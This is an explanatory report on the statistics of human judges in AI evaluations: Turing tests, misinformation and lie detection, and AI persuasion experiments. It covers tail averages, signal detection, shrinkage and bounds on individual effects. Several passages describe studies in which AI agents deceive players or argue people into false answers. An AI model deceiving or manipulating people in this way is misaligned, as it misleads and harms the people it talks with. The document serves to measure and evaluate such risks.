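# How to Summarise Human Judges Who Differ in How Easily They Are Fooled

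## The tests and the people who judge them

Some tests of artificial intelligence measure a system by its effect on people. A person chats with a program, reads a text or hears an argument, and researchers record whether that person takes the machine for a human, believes a false claim or changes their mind about a policy. The best known is the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a human. Newer tests measure how well chatbots deceive or persuade.

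In this report, a judge is the person whose reaction counts, whether an interrogator in a Turing test or a participant in a persuasion experiment. A judge's fooling rate is the share of trials in which the judge falls for a deception, for example by mistaking a machine for a human. A group's fooling rate is the same share calculated over all its judges' trials.

Replacing one judge with another may change a test's result a lot if some people are much easier to fool than others. Anyone who reports a single figure for a whole panel has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, how much each judge's reactions count.

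### Is this a human or a machine?

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing wanted to know whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so the original test compared the machine against a control condition, the same game played only by humans.

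Researchers now run the game in two main forms. In the three-party form, which UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes (fifteen in one replication), the judge must say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges picked it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of about 50%. A rate well above that means judges found the machine more convincing than the person.

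The two-party form is simpler to run, but its results are harder to interpret. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk to one partner, either a human or a machine, and decide whether that partner was human. The result is a pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges said "human". Judges who guess at random again produce a rate of 50%, but judges who trust everybody produce 100%, so 50% can't be the only benchmark. It helps to know how often judges say "human" about real humans, which in this experiment was only 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, because a machine can do well either by imitating people well or by meeting credulous judges. If judges could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, credulity would be the likelier explanation.

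Judges can be tested without a live one-to-one chat. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges a short story and two written answers to it, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked them to pick out the human answer or, in other trials, the machine's. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into small online teams and afterwards asked people to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". The natural baseline in that study is how often people label humans "AI", because judges who cannot tell the difference will apply that label to humans as often as to machines.

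### Is this true or false?

In the usual deception trial, a judge reads a news headline and says whether it is true. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 experiments of this kind. Most such experiments report accuracy, the share of headlines that a judge sorts correctly. When half the headlines are true, a judge who guesses can expect to score 50%, and so can a judge who always answers "true". The fooling rate is the share of false headlines that a judge accepts as true.

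Lie-detection research uses the same trial with a speaker in place of the headline. Its best-known baseline is that untrained people get about 54% right, according to the meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo that *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises.

AI systems can also be the liars. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) is a detective game in which a player puts up to four questions to each of two AI agents. Both agents know the same fictional case, but one has secret permission to deceive. The player then decides which agent to shut off, and a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The deceptive agent may also tell the truth when that suits its strategy, so no single trick question can identify it, and the player has to go by the pattern of the answers.

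### Did the person's mind change?

Persuasion trials have no right answer for the judge to find. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. Ratings can drift for other reasons, such as having just spent a quarter of an hour in a study, so a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive effect is measured in percentage points relative to this group, so a persuader with no influence scores zero.

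That number is an average by definition. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defined the effect as the difference in mean opinion between people who had the persuasive conversation and people who did not. One person's rating might rise by 20 points, but because nobody is in both groups, the comparison can show how much the conversation changed opinion only for groups. This makes it harder to find the most persuadable person than to find the judge who most often mistakes machines for humans.

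*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's opinions and also whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a cash bonus after talking with an AI. It reported odds ratios, meaning the odds of such an action among people who talked with the AI divided by the odds among people who read a set of information cards. A ratio of 1 means that the AI did no better than the cards. The AI could still have influenced people, because the cards were themselves slanted towards one side. A persuasive effect is always relative to some control, so two experiments with different controls don't measure quite the same thing.

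A person can be persuaded without being fooled, because the persuader may be right. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, and they treat deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, as a special case of it. A shift in ratings alone is not enough to tell whether persuasion involved manipulation or deception.

One way to connect the families of tests is to have an AI argue about questions that have correct answers, because persuading someone of a false answer also deceives them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer a two-option puzzle, discuss it for up to five minutes with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, and then answer again. They recorded whether the AI had persuaded the person and how much the person's confidence had changed.

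### Four summaries and two imaginary systems

Suppose a test is over and every judge has a fooling rate. There are four main candidates for turning the list into one number.

The mean is the fooling rate averaged over all the judges in the sample. In a persuasion experiment, it is the average effect. The worst judge is the person in the sample whom the system fooled most often. The tail average is the mean fooling rate among the most easily fooled fraction of judges, such as the top tenth, so it doesn't depend entirely on one person. A vulnerable subgroup is a group that the researchers name before the test because they expect its members to be easier to fool, perhaps due to age, illness, circumstances or a measured trait. The summary is the mean fooling rate within that group.

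In an invented example, 100 judges test two systems. System A fools every judge 30% of the time. System B fools ten of the judges 84% of the time and the other ninety 24% of the time. The mean for B is 0.1 × 84% + 0.9 × 24% = 30%, the same as for A.

| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 30% |
| Worst judge | 30% | 84% |
| Tail average, top tenth | 30% | 84% |
| Tail average, top fifth | 30% | 54% |
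| Vulnerable subgroup (20 judges, 5 of them easily fooled) | 30% | 39% |

The systems are equally deceptive on average. Most people would be slightly safer with B, but ten in a hundred are at serious risk with it, and the mean doesn't show this.

The lower rows show that choosing to look at the tail is not enough. Widening the tail from a tenth to a fifth lowers B's figure from 84% to 54%, because the tail then includes ten of the harder-to-fool judges. The subgroup figure depends on how well the researchers guessed who is easily fooled. If they named the over-seventies, who make up 20 of the judges, and half of the ten easily fooled people were in that group, the subgroup's rate would be 39%. It would be 54% if the group included all ten, and 30%, with no sign of a problem, if it included only two, its proportional share.

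The choice of summary can also reverse a ranking. A third system that fooled everyone 40% of the time would be worse than B by the mean but much better by the tail average. A company choosing which of the two to release, or a regulator setting a limit, would reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on which summary they used.

These figures are true rates, which a real test can only estimate. Judges usually complete only a few trials each, so luck alone would make some of System A's identical judges look more gullible than others.

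### Two ways of being wrong

A fooling rate also doesn't show why a judge was wrong. Two hypothetical judges, Ruth and Daniel, each hold 100 short conversations, 50 with humans and 50 with machines, and label every partner as human or machine. Ruth calls 15 machines human and 15 humans machines. Daniel calls 28 machines human but only 2 humans machines. Both make 30 mistakes, so both are 70% accurate.

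Ruth leans towards neither answer; she just can't always tell humans from machines. Daniel leans towards "human", which he says 76 times in 100. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, separates a judge's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the judge tells humans from machines. It is zero when the judge says "human" to machines as often as to humans. Response bias is the judge's general leaning towards one answer, whatever the evidence. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) applied the theory's formulas to true and false headlines in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. The same formulas give Ruth a d' of about 1.05 and Daniel about 1.60. Daniel is therefore the better detector, even though machines fool him 56% of the time and Ruth only 30%.

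The reverse can also happen. A third judge who says "human" to 15 of the 50 machines has the same fooling rate as Ruth. If that judge also says "human" to 15 of the 50 humans, the low rate reflects only suspicion of everybody and no skill.

Advice meant to protect the most easily fooled people by making them warier will lower their fooling rate, but they will also start rejecting true news and real people. Sultan and colleagues cite an intervention that seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation but had only made them more willing to call things false.

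Trial design can remove part of the problem. In a three-party Turing test, Daniel has to choose which of two partners is human, so he cannot call everyone human. He might still favour whichever partner appears first. Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of bias in their paired answers. Persuasion experiments have no exact equivalent of sensitivity. The closest is probably Jones and colleagues' comparison of arguments for true answers with arguments for false ones. Someone who is swayed equally far by both kinds is open to influence but does not discriminate between them.

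### Whose reaction should count?

People who run or use tests with human judges give several conflicting answers about how to summarise the results when machines fool some judges more easily than others.

The traditional summary is the average judge. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying correctly after five minutes. Some later writers turned this into a 30% pass mark, though Jones and Bergen doubt that Turing meant it as one. Persuasion researchers routinely report means, and the average shift seems close to what one wants to know about a campaign aimed at a whole electorate.

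A swindler who can write to a million people does not need to fool the typical recipient, so for fraud, some would look at the worst judge or the tail average instead. Others would decide in advance which people to protect, as legal rules sometimes do. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits practices that exploit vulnerabilities when significant harm is likely.

Zhao and colleagues give an argument for using the judges who are hardest to fool instead. A machine may pass because its answers are indistinguishable from human ones, or because the judge misses clues that are there. If the question is what the machine can do, rather than how it would affect the public, an unskilled judge's failure is weak evidence.

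The choice of summary may also hardly matter. If judges barely differ once luck is taken out, every summary gives nearly the same number, as it does for System A. Yan and colleagues calculated each participant's sensitivity separately to see whether the poor average hid a few good detectors. They found no sign of any, but each person made about two judgements, so the check could not have revealed much.

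## The statistics of judges who differ

Detecting any difference between judges requires at least two judgements per person. Suppose judge i has a true fooling rate pᵢ, the share of trials in which the machine would fool that judge over an endless run. Across judges, these rates have mean μ and variance τ², called the between-judge variance. Researchers cannot observe pᵢ directly, only xᵢ, the number of times the machine fooled judge i in t trials.

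System A fools every judge 30% of the time, while System B fools a tenth of them 84% of the time and the rest 24%. If each judge has one trial, both systems fool about 30 judges in 100. That share is the only information in the results, so even results from a million judges could not distinguish A from B. A second trial per judge can distinguish them. A fools 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of judges both times. For B the share is the average of pᵢ², which always equals the squared mean plus the variance. B's two kinds of judge lie 54 points above the mean and 6 points below it, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.54² + 0.9 × 0.06² = 0.0324, and B fools 0.09 + 0.0324 = 12.2% of judges twice. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves the general rule that t trials per judge give information about the averages of pᵢ, pᵢ² and so on up to the t-th power, and about nothing else.

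In a panel of 100, the difference is about three judges, which could easily arise by chance. A study that gives each judge two trials would need roughly 330 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting B's variance at the usual 5% significance level.

### Taking luck out of the spread

Observed rates spread out for two reasons: judges differ, and a judge's few trials can go well or badly. The two parts add up:

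variance of observed rates = τ² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/t

Suppose each judge has ten trials. System A's judges are all equally easy to fool, but chance alone gives their observed rates a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021, or a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. Out of 100 such judges, A would fool about 15 of them at most once and about 5 at least six times. For System B, the observed standard deviation would be about 22 points, although the true one is 18.

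The correction is to estimate the chance part and subtract it. If rᵢ = xᵢ/t is the observed rate, then

estimate of τ² = variance of the rᵢ − average of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(t − 1)

The divisor is t − 1 because a short run of trials makes rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) too small on average. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, describe the same subtraction for estimates of how much individual schools raise test scores. For middle schools in one North Carolina district, the correction lowered the standard deviation from 0.153 to 0.143. Luck accounted for little of the spread because schools have hundreds of pupils. It accounts for much more when each judge has only four or five trials.

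The estimate can be negative when chance produces less spread than expected. A negative estimate suggests that the variance is small or undetectable, but it doesn't prove that judges are identical. A confidence interval is more informative than a reported zero.

### The mean and its margin of error

The mean is the easiest summary to estimate. Its formula is (1/n) × Σ xᵢ/t for n judges, and it estimates μ without bias however few trials each judge completes. The best design for estimating the mean alone is one trial per judge. With B's variance, 1,000 trials spread over 1,000 judges give a standard error of 1.4 points, while the same number spread over 100 judges gives 2.2. But one trial per judge is useless for estimating the worst judge's rate or the tail average.

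Researchers who treat all the trials as independent will report 1.4 points in both cases. The size of this error depends on how consistent each judge is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two statistical models of repeated judgements by language models. On one benchmark, the model that assumed independence produced intervals about one-twelfth as wide as those from the model that allowed for correlation. People are probably less consistent than language models, so the difference is unlikely to be as large for them, but assuming independence still makes the intervals too narrow.

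The beta-binomial is the usual model that allows for correlation. It assumes that judges' true rates follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that each judge's count varies by chance around their own rate. *bayes4psy* (2019), a statistics package for psychologists, describes the curve by the group's mean rate, μ, and a scale parameter, here written κ. The between-judge variance is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), so judges are alike when κ is large. A mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0324 give a κ of about 5.5.

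A mixed-effects logistic regression serves a similar purpose and can also allow for differences between the items judged. It models the log-odds that the machine fools judge i on item j as a constant plus a judge effect plus an item effect, and estimates how much each kind of effect varies. Item effects matter when judges see different headlines or meet different conversation partners. If the model has only judge effects, a judge who happens to get the most convincing ones will look more gullible than they are.

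Unequal numbers of trials can also mislead. Suppose 50 judges with a fooling rate of 40% play two games each, while 50 judges with a rate of 20% play ten each. The average judge has a rate of 30%, but the machine wins only 23% of all games. *Beta-binomial/gamma-Poisson regression models for repeated counts with random parameters* (2010) handles such data by modelling the number of trials together with the number of successes. A simpler remedy is to give every judge the same number of games.

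### Estimating one judge at a time

Someone who wants to know about a particular judge could take the observed rate at face value, but the other judges' results are informative too. If a panel's results look like System A's, a judge whom the machine fooled in four trials out of four was almost certainly unlucky. Shrinkage uses this information by pulling each noisy estimate towards the mean. In the beta-binomial model,

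shrunken rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = t/(t + κ)

With four trials and a κ of 5.5, w is about 0.42, so the shrunken rate of the judge with four out of four is about 60%. With forty trials, w would be 0.88, and the shrunken rate would depend mostly on the judge's own results.

Shrinkage also helps when judges have completed different numbers of trials. A ranking by observed rate tends to put the judges with the fewest trials at the top and bottom, because their rates are the noisiest. Shrinkage pulls those judges' estimated rates most strongly toward the group average, as *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) explains.

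Shrinkage improves average accuracy, but Hull and Kolesár show that it gives a worse estimate than the raw figure for any unit far enough from the mean. For four-trial judges with System B's variance, this happens beyond about 1.8 standard deviations, and B's gullible judges are 3 standard deviations out. A researcher who knew that B had exactly two kinds of judge would put the four-out-of-four judge at 81%, well above the beta-binomial's 60%. Shrinkage therefore works well for describing judges in general but poorly for measuring how badly a system affects the most gullible ones, who are often the reason for looking at individuals.

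### The worst judge

The worst judge's rate is the maximum of the xᵢ/t, and it's hard to say what it estimates. Suppose 100 judges each have a true rate of 30%, as with System A, and each does four trials. The chance that the machine fools a given judge every time is 0.3⁴ = 0.81%, so the chance that it fools at least one of the 100 every time is 1 − 0.9919¹⁰⁰, or about 56%. With 1,000 judges it is 99.97%. A large enough panel will therefore almost always contain a judge with an observed rate of 100%, even when nobody is unusually gullible.

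More trials per judge help slowly. With ten trials each, the worst of 100 identical judges will most often have a rate of 70%.

The cause is selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking the best of several treatments in an experiment, points out that each estimate is unbiased until someone selects the highest one. The highest estimate tends to belong to a treatment that had good luck as well as a good true value. The paper suggests shrinkage, but cautions that this can pull the winner's estimate down too far when one treatment really is much better than the rest.

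Even after correcting for luck, the highest true rate of being fooled tends to rise with the number of judges, because a larger panel is more likely to include unusually gullible people. If one person in a thousand is defenceless against a chatbot, a panel of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including such a person. Two labs testing the same system could therefore report very different worst judges because one recruited more people. The worst judge's result can reasonably be used as a reason for further testing. A researcher who invites that person back for fifty more trials will find out whether the first four were a fluke.

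### The tail average

If the tail is a fraction q of the judges, and Q(u) is the rate below which a share u of judges fall, then

tail average = (1/q) × the integral of Q(u) from u = 1 − q to 1

For the top tenth of 100 judges, this is the mean of the ten highest true rates. Financial risk managers apply the same formula to losses and call it expected shortfall. This mean is steadier than the maximum because it averages over several people and because its target, the top tenth of the population, is the same however many judges a lab recruits.

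It can still be badly wrong if the researcher simply averages the ten highest observed rates. The table shows roughly what would happen in a large panel with four trials per judge.

| How the researcher computes the top-tenth average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rates (unknown in practice) | 30% | 84% |
| Observed rates | 73% | 88% |
| Shrunken rates, beta-binomial | 30% | 55% |
| Shrunken rates, stretched to the right variance | 30% | 68% |
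| Fresh trials for the judges who came top | 30% | 68% |

The observed rates make A look almost as dangerous as B. Adding judges won't fix this, because the bias depends on how many trials each judge has. With twenty trials per judge instead of four, A's figure would fall from 73% to about 49%.

Shrunken rates err in the opposite direction. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, discusses Louis and Ghosh's theorem that a set of shrunken estimates is less spread out than the true values are likely to be. For Hull and Kolesár's middle schools, the standard deviation was 0.114 after shrinkage, compared with a corrected estimate of 0.143. One remedy is constrained Bayes, which stretches the shrunken estimates until they have the right variance. Another is the "triple-goal" method, which is designed to produce good individual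 estimates, ranks and overall distribution at once. In Ginestet's simulations, the triple-goal method came closest to the best possible estimates of quantiles, such as the cut-off for the top quarter.

Fresh trials can estimate the tail average without a model. The researcher picks the top tenth on the first set of trials, runs a second set with the same people and reports only the second result. For A this gives the right answer. For B it gives 68%, because some of the ten people selected were ordinary judges who had bad luck. On average, fresh trials can't overstate the tail average, because no group of ten can have a higher average true rate than the true top ten. Observed rates do overstate it, so on average the truth lies between the two results, here between 68% and 88%, and a researcher can report both as a range.

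The mean and variance don't determine the tail, which limits every method that relies on them. A hypothetical System C that fools half its judges 12% of the time and the other half 48% of the time has the same mean (30%) and variance (0.0324) as B.

| Distribution of judges' true rates | Fooled in 2 trials of 2 | Fooled in 3 trials of 3 | Top-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B: a tenth at 84%, the rest at 24% | 12.2% | 7.2% | 84% |
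| Beta distribution with the same mean and variance | 12.2% | 6.0% | 65% |
| System C: half at 12%, half at 48% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 48% |

With two trials per judge, these three cases cannot be told apart however many judges are tested, although their tail averages range from 48% to 84%. A researcher who fits a beta-binomial model will get 65% in all three cases, because of the shape the model assumes for the curve. A third trial per judge separates the cases in principle, but the differences are so small that detecting them would take a very large panel.

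Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, study a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution of true rates. It searches all possible distributions for the one that makes the observed counts most probable. They trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to recover the distribution of ability from short tests. They compare the method with a plain histogram of observed rates, whose error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials per person, however many people take part. When trials are few, the error of maximum likelihood shrinks faster, in proportion to the number of trials. But it is still subject to a limit that Tian and colleagues derived. For any method, some distributions lead to an average error in judges' rates of more than 1/(4t), where t is the number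 of trials per judge. With four trials, that is about 6 percentage points. This is an average over all judges, and the error could be concentrated in the top tenth, where it would be much larger.

Someone who cares about the tail should use the budget for more trials per judge, even though this means fewer judges and a less precise mean.

### Subgroups chosen before and after the test

The vulnerable-subgroup summary is an ordinary mean, (1/m) × Σ xᵢ/t, over the m judges in a named group. It avoids the selection problem if the researchers name the group before they see any results. Its main weakness is that m is usually small. In the original example with System B, the 20 judges in the subgroup had a rate of 39%. With four trials each, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the 95% interval would run from roughly 24% to 54%. Given that uncertainty, the subgroup might be no more vulnerable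 than the other judges.

Persuasion experiments need even larger samples to compare subgroups, because the effect within each subgroup is already a difference between two groups. The comparison estimates a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Gelman (2023) calculates the required sample size in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose an experiment has N people, half of them exposed to persuasion, and their ratings have standard deviation σ. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 and has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the same statistical power requires 4² = 16 times as many people.

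The halving is an assumption. It corresponds to effects of, say, 15 points in one group and 25 in the other. With effects of 10 and 30, the multiple is 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1. So a study needs no extra people to detect a difference when only one group is affected, but it needs many more to detect a moderate difference in vulnerability. These figures assume that the two groups are the same size. If the vulnerable group is a tenth of the sample, the study needs nearly three times as many people as it would with equal groups.

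Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates the sample size needed to test for a moderator that weakens an effect by 70%. If the original two-group study had 100 people in total, the study of the moderator needs 800.

Small studies often miss interactions and exaggerate the ones they detect. In Gelman's example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and estimates of the interactions that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. Data Colada describes a common error in which researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in the other and conclude that the groups differ. This pattern often arises when both groups respond in the same way, so researchers have to test the difference itself.

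Searching through many groups raises the same problem as looking for the worst judge. Suppose 400 judges, all with a true rate of 30% and four trials each, are split into 20 groups of 20. The highest observed group rate will be about 40% by luck alone. If the researcher tests each group separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.25%, keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes real differences harder to find. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) gives a way to estimate how exceptional a group really is, by calculating how likely the data would be given that this group came out on top. This method works well with shrinkage, particularly when true differences between groups are small compared with the noise.

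The cheaper protection is to decide in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly give people access to an AI system and measure what happens to them. One of them tells researchers to name their subgroups and outcomes beforehand and to test interactions, on the ground that an average can mask harm to some people. The guidelines also recommend:

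- measuring people's experience with AI and their expertise in the subject before assigning them to groups
- labelling any subgroup analysis that was not planned as exploratory
- saying openly when a study is too small for its subgroup comparisons
- using a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI

The stricter threshold raises the sample needed for 80% power by about 70%. The guidelines say that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect, which is Gelman's figure for an interaction as large as that effect. A study planned with this figure would be far too small to detect the smaller interactions that he considers typical. The guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and psychology, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI research.

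### Why persuasion is harder

In a Turing test, each trial with a machine shows whether the machine fooled the judge. A persuasion experiment doesn't show whether persuasion changed a particular person's rating, because nobody is in both the persuaded group and the control group. Y(1) is the rating a person would give after persuasion, and Y(0) is the rating the same person would give without it. The individual effect is D = Y(1) − Y(0). Random assignment lets us estimate the average of D but not its spread. An average shift of 5 points could be 5 points for everyone, or 50 points for a tenth of people and nothing for the rest. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, plot several such patterns with the same average and note that the average also depends on who is in the study.

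The problem is easiest to see with yes-or-no opinions. Suppose 40% of the control group support a policy and 45% of the persuaded group do. The AI may have won over 5% of people and lost nobody, or it may have won over 45% and driven away 40%. The data fit both possibilities and everything in between. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, discusses the same limit for any proposed change to the status quo, where an experiment can generally only set bounds on the fraction of people whom the change harms.

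Dividing people into subgroups doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes two subgroups of patients in which treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. The treatment saves 20% of patients in one subgroup and harms nobody, while in the other it saves 50% and kills 30%. Comparing survival rates can't reveal this difference because the rates are the same in both subgroups.

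#### What bounds can recover

For ratings on a scale, the corresponding limits are known as Makarov bounds. As *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) recounts, Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found them in 1982 in answer to a question of Kolmogorov's, and Fan and Park brought them into the study of causal effects in 2010. If F₁ and F₀ are the cumulative distributions of ratings in the persuaded and control groups, then for any shift d,

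share of people with an effect of at most d ≥ the largest value, over all ratings y, of F₁(y) − F₀(y − d)

Suppose ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the persuaded group's average is 5 points higher. Under the formula, up to 37% of people could have moved by more than 50 points, provided that others moved the other way, so the bound is nearly useless as a safety assurance.

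The bound becomes much tighter if researchers ask for each person's opinion beforehand, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and compare changes instead of final ratings. Ratings differ a lot between people, but each person's rating may change only a little in 15 minutes. If changes in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points, the upper limit on the share who moved more than 50 points falls from 37% to about 2%, which would rule out the scenario in which a tenth of people moved by 50. Further assumptions can narrow the range again, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) lists several that statisticians have used, including restrictions on how the two potential outcomes are related.

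#### What variance comparisons can recover

If persuasion moves everyone by the same amount, it shifts the distribution of ratings without widening it. A difference in spread between the two groups therefore shows that effects vary. The relation is

variance of Y(1) = variance of Y(0) + variance of D + 2 × covariance of Y(0) and D

Suppose the control group's standard deviation is 25 points and the AI moves a random tenth of people by 50 points. The variance of D is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50² = 225, which raises the persuaded group's standard deviation to about 29. A study with a few hundred people per group could probably detect that increase.

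Comparing spreads can reveal that effects differ between people, but equal spreads don't show that effects are equal, because the covariance between starting point and effect can be negative. People who already rate a policy at 90 can't go up by 50 points, so the largest shifts will tend to occur among people who start low. In this example, a correlation of −0.3 between starting point and effect would completely cancel the widening.

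#### What repeated exposure can recover

Researchers can estimate individual effects more accurately by exposing each person many times. Someone might discuss ten topics with an AI that argues for a position on five of them, chosen at random, and chats neutrally about the rest. The difference between the person's average change on the two sets estimates how persuadable that person is. If changes on a single topic have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.3 points and a chance variance of 40. A researcher can subtract this 40 from the observed variance of the estimates across people, just as with fooling rates. An observed variance of 65, for example, would leave 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 points in people's true persuadability.

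This makes repeated exposure the natural way to meet another request in the 2026 guidelines, that researchers report the range or variance of individual effects. Researchers can't estimate either figure from an ordinary trial with one conversation per person without strong assumptions. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes the same point about the probability that a treatment benefits a patient, and adds that people commonly misunderstand it.

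Experiments on different groups of people can sometimes replace exposing the same people repeatedly. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) shows how, with persuasion as one of its examples. The method assumes that people who would otherwise oppose a policy have some fixed chance of favouring it after persuasion, and that people who would otherwise support it have another. Suppose support rises from 40% to 45% in one trial and from 60% to 63% in a second. If the two chances are the same in both trials, solving a pair of equations shows that 9% of opponents change sides and 99% of supporters stay. In the first trial, the AI would then have won over 5.4% of people and lost 0.4%. The result depends entirely on the chances being the same in both trials, which is doubtful if the trials recruited different kinds of people or used different topics.

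Repeated exposure has its own weakness, which is order effects. Gelman and colleagues regard these as generally unavoidable when the same person goes through both conditions. A participant may grow tired, or become wary after noticing that the AI keeps arguing. Each topic can also be used only once per person, because people can't unhear an argument. The method measures a person's average persuadability across topics, so someone who is hard to persuade on nine topics and very easy to persuade on the tenth will look like a fairly resistant judge.

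## Which risk calls for which summary

Researchers use panels of judges for two different jobs. The first is to find out whether a machine's conversation differs detectably from a human's. This calls for a sensitive test, so it makes sense to give skilled judges more weight and to ignore people who answer at random. The second is to represent the people who will talk to the machine after its release. Here the poor judges are part of the finding, and giving them less weight because the machine fooled them would understate the risk.

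One test can serve both purposes, but its results usually need more than one summary number. If a few experts spot a machine every time and everyone else guesses, there is a detectable difference, but most of the public is still unprotected.

### Judges as an instrument

People who run a Turing test already know which partner is the machine. They use judges to find out whether the conversations contain enough clues to identify it. Any one judge may miss some clues, so the accuracy of the panel's combined verdict measures this better than the average judge's accuracy.

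When judges' mean accuracy is 70%, a panel that decides by majority vote can still catch the machine almost every time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the simplest case, in which judges are equally accurate and reach their verdicts independently. If five such judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%. The chances for four and five are 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such judges, it is right 98% of the time.

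The theorem also implies that when each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Accuracy can fall below 50% in a three-party Turing test if judges find the machine more convincing than the human. But judges who reliably pick the wrong partner can evidently tell the two apart, and a researcher who knows their record can reverse their verdict. Judges are therefore least useful as an instrument when their accuracy is 50%.

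A simple majority is wasteful when judges differ in skill. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent judges when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each verdict gets a weight proportional to

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's accuracy. With logarithms to base 10, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 0.954 and a judge who is right 60% of the time has 0.176. Five of the weaker judges add up to 0.880, so the strong judge outvotes them. The odds explain why. If the strong judge says "machine", that multiplies the odds of a machine by 9. Each weaker judge who says "human" divides them by 1.5, and five of them divide by 7.6. The odds still slightly favour "machine", with a probability of 54%. A sixth dissenter would tip the balance.

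In Shapley and Grofman's example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either good judge alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the weaker judges matter only when the two good ones disagree.

The weights depend on knowing how accurate each judge is. A judge who gets all four verdicts right has an observed accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, but about six in every 100 people would do that well by flipping a coin. A researcher can reduce this problem by measuring accuracy in a separate qualifying round and shrinking the results towards the mean.

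The formula also assumes that judges are as accurate about machines as about humans. Daniel, the imaginary judge who leans towards "human", recognises 22 of 50 machines and 48 of 50 humans, so he says "machine" for 44% of machines and 4% of humans. That verdict therefore multiplies the odds of a machine by 11, while his "human" verdict multiplies the odds of a human by only 1.7. Ruth, who leans neither way, multiplies the odds of whichever answer she gives by 2.3. A "machine" verdict from Daniel is therefore nearly as strong as three verdicts from Ruth, but a "human" verdict from him is weaker than one of hers.

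#### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the usual causes, including shared evidence, assumptions and distractions such as noise.

Suppose the judges on a panel all read the same transcript. In five-sixths of transcripts the machine is easy to spot, and each judge is right 80% of the time. In the rest it is unusually convincing, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. The average judge is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if the judges were independent. Even a panel of a million would reach only 83%, slightly less than five independent judges, because its majority would be wrong about every convincing transcript.

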